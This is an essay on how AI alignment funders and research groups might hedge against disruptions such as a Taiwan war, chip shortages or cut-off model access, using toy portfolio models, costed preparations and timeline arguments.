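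Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued for it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). A climate charity that owns oil shares, for example, has more to spend when the oil business is booming and emissions are rising. By the same reasoning, an alignment donor should own AI shares, because they would probably rise sharply if AI advanced faster than expected, when alignment research was most urgent.

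Critics reply that a donor who profits from AI companies may become reluctant to criticise them or to support rules that would cost them money. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the results of their AI policy grants, but this also gives up the hedge.

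Another objection to holding AI shares is that, although they rise if AI progress is fast, they would crash if a war stopped Taiwan's factories. To see when this matters, suppose a donor can hold each dollar in AI shares or in cash for a year, and both have the same average return.

| Situation | Probability | A dollar in AI shares becomes | A dollar in cash becomes | Good done by each dollar given |
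|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 70% | $0.80 | $1 | 1 |
| Very fast progress | 20% | $2 | $1 | 2 |
| War over Taiwan | 10% | $0.40 | $1 | *w* |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 1.36 + 0.04*w* for AI shares and 1.10 + 0.10*w* for cash. AI shares do more good unless *w* is above about 4.3, meaning that a dollar given during a war does more than four times as much good as one given in ordinary times. A wartime dollar might do that much good, because a small grant could save an experienced team from closing when other donors have lost their money, but it would buy less compute.

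The answer changes if other donors already own AI shares, which is close to the real situation. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff hold huge amounts of them, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Very fast AI progress would make all these donors richer at once, and the field might struggle to use the extra money. If that reduced the good done by an extra dollar from 2 to 1, cash would be a better choice than AI shares whenever *w* was above 1. A new donor who made a fortune in shipping or property would help the field more by not investing it in AI.

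Donors who want to keep their AI shares could buy put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price even after a crash. The options cost money every year, and a war could make it hard to use them. When the First World War began in 1914, the New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months. A simpler precaution is to sell enough shares to cover several years of grants and keep the proceeds in cash or short-term government bonds. Donors could also protect grant money from a later crash by paying grantees several years in advance.

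## How could a research portfolio be hedged?

A funder can hedge against disruption by moving money towards research that would survive it. A research group can also make cheap preparations, such as storing copies of open-weight models, that would let it switch to another plan if the original one fails. In a simple model, a good preparation can be worth several times as much as moving the money.

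RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, developed a useful vocabulary for such planning when the US Army wanted to look 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) begins by identifying which assumptions behind a plan could fail. A shaping action is meant to control whether an assumption fails, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. A signpost is an event that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less secure.

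A later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a driver with an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing theirs is a hedging action. An alignment group might assume that it will still have access to a closed American model next year. Asking Washington to exempt safety researchers from any future ban would be a shaping action, and learning to run the same experiments on an open model would be a hedging action.

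### A toy portfolio

Suppose a funder divides a budget among work that needs frontier models, work on open models, and theory, and faces four possible futures. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Future | Probability | Frontier-model work | Open-model work | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Chips cut | 10% | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Model access cut | 10% | 1 | 6 | 3 |
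| Secrecy | 10% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected yield | | 7.7 | 5.6 | 3 |

*Useful research produced if the whole budget went to one kind of work.*

The expected yield of frontier-model work is 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.7, which is the highest of the options. A sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so each extra dollar spent on one kind of work usually achieves less than the one before. The model therefore uses square-root returns, so a quarter of the budget produces half the results of the full budget. Without diminishing returns, frontier-model work would get all the money.

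If *x* is an agenda's share of the budget and *m* is its expected yield, the agenda produces *m*√*x*. An extra dollar then adds results in proportion to *m*/(2√*x*). At the best split, this amount is the same for all three agendas, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would increase the total. So √*x* is proportional to *m*, and each share is proportional to the square of the expected yield.

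The three squares are 59.29, 31.36 and 9, which add up to 99.65. The best split is therefore about 60% for frontier-model work, 31% for open-model work and 9% for theory. If calm were certain, the split would be 69%, 25% and 6%, in the same order. If each disruption had a 20% chance, it would be 45%, 41% and 14%.

Because of diminishing returns, a funder who expected no disruption would still spend 31% of the budget outside frontier-model work. The risk of disruption raises this share to about 40%.

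That conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish. If results grew in direct proportion to money, the funder would put the whole budget into frontier-model work until the chance of each disruption passed 21%, and then switch it all to open models. In a middle case, where results grow with the 0.8 power of money, the funder would spend only 7% of the budget outside frontier-model work if there were no risk of disruption, and about 18% with the original risks. Disruption would then account for more than half of that outside spending. No one seems to have measured the right exponent for alignment research well.

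### Changing the assumptions

With square-root returns, the split also depends on the yields. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Frontier-model work | Open-model work | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| Frontier-model work yields nothing in any disruption | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Frontier-model work yields 8 in calm, instead of 10 | 50% | 39% | 11% |
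| Theory yields 5 in every future, instead of 3 | 51% | 27% | 22% |
| All three disruptions arrive together, with a 30% chance | 61% | 28% | 11% |

*Rounded so that each row adds up to 100%. In the last row, frontier-model work yields 0 after a disruption, open-model work 2 and theory 3.*

Assuming that frontier-model work would be useless in every disruption shifts only about five percentage points of the budget, while a more modest change to its assumed yield in calm times shifts ten. A funder who thinks theory is somewhat more useful than the original figures suggest would more than double theory's share. Funders therefore have more to gain from finding out which research is useful in ordinary times than from refining their estimate of the chance of war.

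Correlated risk barely changes the split, but it matters a lot for preparations, because a stored model is little use to a group that can't rent the chips to run it.

### What moving the money achieves

The best split gives a total expected result of 9.98 (the square root of 99.65). A funder who ignored the risks and used the split for a calm future would expect 9.93, so moving money to hedge improves the expected result by only 0.5%. With square-root returns, raising the budget by about 1% would give the same improvement.

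The gain is larger in the futures the hedge is meant for. If access to frontier models ended, the hedged portfolio would produce 10% more than the unhedged one, while in a calm future it would produce 0.5% less. That trade is worthwhile for a funder who particularly fears that research would collapse after a government order.

Preparing for a disruption can achieve more because it changes the yields. Suppose an access agreement would let enough researchers keep using frontier models after a cut-off to raise the yield of frontier-model work in that future from 1 to 7. The expected yield of that work would rise to 8.3, and the total result would rise by 4.7%. The funder could spend almost 9% of the budget on the agreement before it stopped being worthwhile.

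Funders can spread money across groups, but a small research group should concentrate on one kind of work and prepare to continue it through a disruption. A team of three interpretability researchers would gain little from copying the funder's split and spending a day every two weeks on theory.

### Seven preparations and their costs

The preparations below would suit a nonprofit that spends $10 million a year. Only the chip prices come from published estimates, and the other costs are rough guesses.

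| Preparation | Possible cost | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning 32 AI chips | $1 million to $1.6 million, once | Chip shortages and higher rents | Loss of closed models |
| Storing open models and data | A few thousand dollars a year | An end to new releases or downloads | A ban on using the stored models |
| Teams in several countries | $300,000 a year | Lost visas, or trouble with one government | A worldwide chip shortage |
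| Staff with security clearances | $200,000 a year | Secrecy, for the few people cleared | Uncleared colleagues and the public |
| Agreed access between governments | Mostly officials' time | Loss of closed models in peacetime | Chip shortages |
| Early publication | $100,000 a year | Secrecy, for results already published | Secrecy, for later discoveries |
| Written handover plans | $100,000, once | Sudden loss of staff | Loss of models or chips |

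**Owned servers.** Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for very large clusters works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. A nonprofit would pay more for each chip because it buys so few, but it wouldn't have to build a data centre. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, renting 32 chips all year would cost about $770,000. A group that kept its chips busy would recover the purchase price in 15 to 25 months, not counting electricity and maintenance, while one that used them only 30% of the time would need more than four years.

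In the toy portfolio, if a group rented all its chips, a shortage might cut its yield from open-model work from 5 to 2. Owning servers that restored the yield to 5 might then be worth 3.3% of the group's budget, or about $330,000 a year. The cost of 32 chips, spread over four years, is $240,000 to $400,000 a year. The purchase would be roughly worthwhile as insurance alone, and clearly worthwhile for a group that also used the chips every day.

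GPU rental prices have been unstable enough to make buying GPUs risky as an investment. H100 rents had risen by 40% by the spring of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. That month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rental prices for two of Nvidia's newer chips had moved in opposite directions within one week.

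A long rental contract is a compromise between short-term rental and ownership. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that between May and November the spot price of renting a B200 rose by 28%, while the price of a two-year contract rose by only 14%. A contract protects a group from rising rents, but in a war the provider might have to give the government priority, and a server the group owns is harder to take away.

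**Stored models and data.** A compressed copy of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes. A group could keep 20 models of that size in three separate places on a few thousand dollars' worth of disks. It should also store the software that runs them, the data sets and tests it uses, and the licences.

Running such a model costs far more than storing it. Its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices. Ten groups could split that cost, paying $190,000 to $320,000 each, or choose a smaller model that fits on one server.

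Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping local copies of open-weight models because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a closed model. They describe reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association of smaller technology companies wrote to the government in protest, arguing that it should distinguish between using a service run from China and running published weights on American machines. A rule based on that distinction would leave stored copies legal.

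A second office in another country lets colleagues continue when one country refuses a visa or stops a project. The $300,000 might pay for a small legal and administrative team, on top of the researchers' salaries. The office would need its own authority to spend money and its own copies of the work, or it would stop when headquarters did. A second office would not have preserved access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because the American order covered foreigners everywhere.

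**Security clearances.** A few cleared staff could continue studying models inside a classified project. An American nonprofit needs a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor it before its staff can get clearances. The cost in the table covers a security officer and some training, but not a secure building. The cleared researchers could warn the people running the project about a danger, but couldn't explain it to most of their colleagues.

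**Agreed access between governments.** Woodward and Rogoyski want access agreements between governments to include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if a government breaks its promise. Such an agreement is partly a shaping action, because it makes a cut-off less likely as well as less damaging. A research group can ask its own government to include safety evaluators in the exemptions. It can also ask the AI company for notice before a withdrawal, although a company can't promise to delay obeying an order. These measures wouldn't increase the supply of chips, and a government at war might ignore the agreement.

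Research teams could hedge against a secrecy order by publishing sooner. If a team working with an AI company usually waits six months before publishing, an order could block the release of half a year of its results. For a group that spends $10 million a year and does all its research this way, that is about $5 million worth of work. Publishing after two months would reduce it to about $1.7 million, but would leave less time to find errors and to consider whether a method would help people build more capable or more dangerous models. Early publication also wouldn't protect discoveries made after the order.

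**Written handover plans.** A plan should explain, in terms a stranger could follow, what each experiment was for, where to find the code and data, which results the team trusts and what it would do next. If ten project teams each spent two person-weeks on this, it would cost almost $100,000 in total, at $250,000 per person a year. The plans would help if researchers were laid off or lost their visas. They can't fully replace the judgement of someone who has run the experiments, and they are little use if the new team has no suitable model.

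All seven hedges would cost the nonprofit roughly a tenth of its budget each year. Storing models, writing handover plans and publishing earlier would cost about 2% in the first year, and together give some protection against three problems. A group could start with those and buy servers when its computing contract next came up for renewal.

### Rehearsals and signposts

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to practise switching to an open model. A research team could spend one week a year using only its stored models and its own machines. It would soon find out whether its tests relied on a closed model to judge the answers, or whether important software had to contact a foreign server before starting.

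Woodward and Rogoyski cite a national security memorandum from June 2026 in which the US government similarly tells its agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and to keep control of the systems they rely on.

Groups can also decide in advance which warning signs would lead them to hedge more. If China began inspecting ships bound for Taiwan, a group might extend its chip rentals that day. If the United States sanctioned the developer of an open model the group uses, it could move its experiments to another model. Writing these rules down makes it harder for busy managers to explain a warning away.

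Some disruptions, such as the order against Fable 5, come without a usable warning, so preparations that take weeks have to be in place before the signpost appears.

Dewar found that planners often overlook an assumption because everyone shares it. In late 2000, a manufacturer's plans all assumed that the American economy would keep booming, and its head of planning had not noticed the assumption. The market turned before the company had finished considering a downturn. An alignment group might similarly assume that it will remain legal to discuss published research with colleagues in China.

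### Will advanced AI arrive first?

One objection to hedging is that AI may transform research before any of these disruptions happens. The newsletter Multiplier summarises Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts as roughly a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031.

If the risk of a conflict over Taiwan were 2% a year, the chance of one before March 2031 would be about 8%. At 5% a year, it would be about 20%. At either rate, full automation is more likely to come first, which weakens the case for preparations that take five years to become useful, such as training a new generation of theorists in a second country.

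It is a poor argument against storing models this month. Disruptions can also happen without a war, as the order of June 2026 showed. Rapid progress in AI might make government control and secrecy more likely, because officials would have a more powerful technology to protect. Automated alignment researchers would need chips, so owning servers might become more valuable after automation.

Important decisions about AI could also remain after that point. According to Multiplier, Greenblatt expects only about 15% of the most important ones to be made before 2029, with 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later.

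### Should slower futures count for more?

A chip shortage would slow AI development. If alignment research achieved more in slower futures, a funder would have a reason to give those futures more weight than their probability alone justifies.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some support for this. It compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be if humans stayed in control.

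Two researchers estimated that second factor separately. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to improve or reconcile those values. One got 0.21 for the 2027 future and 0.27 for the 2035 one, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. The same reduction in takeover risk is therefore worth more in the 2035 future than in the 2027 one, by about 30% on the first researcher's estimates and about 50% on the second's.

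Forethought nevertheless suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately may do more good in the earlier future, because fewer people would be working on the problem and their work could reduce the risk more. Donors may do better to aim for the later future, since organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. The two researchers put little trust in their numbers and say that on another day they might have ranked the earliest future highest.

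Multiplier argues for the opposite weighting. Compared with work from 2029 to 2036, it counts earlier work three times as heavily and later work a third as heavily. This raises the pre-2029 share of total importance from 15% to about 44%. Early work gets more weight because few people are doing it and researchers can see which companies, methods and politicians matter. But Multiplier adapted the weights from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they could be completely wrong.

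Forethought's slower futures are attractive because the field has more years to gather money and people, and governments have time to learn. A future slowed by war would also lack most of these advantages, since donors may be poorer and governments less willing to cooperate. A funder should hesitate to apply the 30% to 50% premium to a future slowed by a wartime chip shortage.

In the toy portfolio, the disagreement hardly affects the split. If results in the chip-cut future counted for 50% more, frontier-model work would get 59% of the budget instead of 60%. It would get 56% if they counted three times as much, and 61% if they counted a third as much. The weighting matters more for choosing between research that a team can finish next year and programmes that take a decade to produce results.

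Detailed plans are useful whatever weights a funder uses. Forethought considers plans based on existing safety techniques most valuable if AI arrives soon, because nobody would have time to develop better techniques. A well-written handover plan could serve that purpose and also help a team recover from a war.

### Could preparing for secrecy encourage it?

If leading alignment groups arranged security clearances and planned for classified work, officials might find secrecy easier to defend. They could say that respected safety researchers were already inside the project, even though secrecy rules would stop those researchers from disagreeing publicly. A nonprofit that depended on a classified contract would also have a financial reason not to complain.

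A group could refuse to prepare for work on a classified AI project, but that would probably not stop a government that believed it was losing a war. The project would then have fewer people able to recognise a dangerous model. The cryptographers' voluntary arrangement with the NSA showed that cooperating with a secretive agency does not always lead to more secrecy, but researchers inside a classified AI project would have much less freedom to publish than the cryptographers did.

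A reasonable compromise is for a few members of a research group to get security clearances while the rest stay free to criticise the project. Before accepting access, the group could ask for public summaries of unresolved safety disputes, a protected way to warn Congress and a date for reviewing whether the work still needs to be secret. Publishing early discourages secrecy, since officials gain little from classifying work that is already public.

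### Would preventing a war do more good?

Some people would rather spend the money on making a war less likely. Joel McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby and claims no expertise in the subject, estimated in 2025 that an invasion of Taiwan adds about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity before 2100.

Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 percentage points. McGuire multiplied the chance of an invasion, the chance that the United States would intervene, and a 5% chance that intervention would lead to nuclear war. Forecasters put the chance of intervention at 62%, and McGuire draws on estimates of 25% to 37% for an invasion within a decade. A 30% chance of invasion, for example, would give the 0.9 points.

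The other 0.6 points come from lost cooperation on AI and biological threats. McGuire starts with a 10% risk of catastrophe from these two sources, which is an average of forecasts by subject experts and by people with a strong forecasting record. The calculation assumes that:

- people could remove 40% of this risk;
- 75% of that reduction depends on international coordination;
- 65% of the coordinated part depends on the United States and China working together.

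Multiplying these figures gives about 2 percentage points. McGuire assumes that an invasion would reduce the prospects for cooperation by a third, which adds about 0.6 points to the risk.

The two figures don't seem comparable. The nuclear figure already accounts for the chance that no invasion happens, while the cooperation figure appears to describe the harm if one does. Multiplying the cooperation figure by a 30% chance of invasion would reduce it to 0.2 points and the total to 1.1. The estimate also leaves out the effect of losing Taiwan's chips, which could give researchers more time or make the race to build AI closer.

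McGuire then considers doubling Taiwan's defence budget, which would cost about $17 billion a year. An old military rule is that attackers need three times as many troops as defenders. If China could send 650,000 soldiers, Taiwan would need more than 200,000 ground troops, about twice its present number. McGuire guesses that doubling the budget would halve the risk of invasion and save 6.6 million lives on average, at about $2,600 each, compared with around $5,000 for the best global health charities.

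But this compares one year's spending with a reduction in risk that would take much longer to achieve. If Taiwan had to keep up the larger budget for ten years, the cost would be about $26,000 per life. McGuire thinks cheaper measures might work almost as well, such as buying drones and mines, training reserves that China would take seriously, and avoiding symbolic visits by American politicians that anger Beijing.

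Alignment funders could not pay for the larger budget. The funders in Manifund's table expect to give less than $1.9 billion in total to AI safety in 2026, about a ninth of one year's cost. They could pay for studies of which weapons or diplomatic steps would deter an invasion most cheaply. But an alignment organisation that openly campaigned to arm Taiwan might lose its Chinese colleagues, who provide one of the few ways to discuss AI safety with China.

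The benefit to alignment research alone would justify only a small part of the spending on preventing a war. If a funder could remove the chip-cut future from the toy portfolio and add its 10% probability to the calm one, the change would be worth just under 10% of the research budget. Across all the funders in Manifund's table, that comes to about $180 million a year. The case for spending billions has to rest on the deaths a war would cause and the risk of nuclear escalation.
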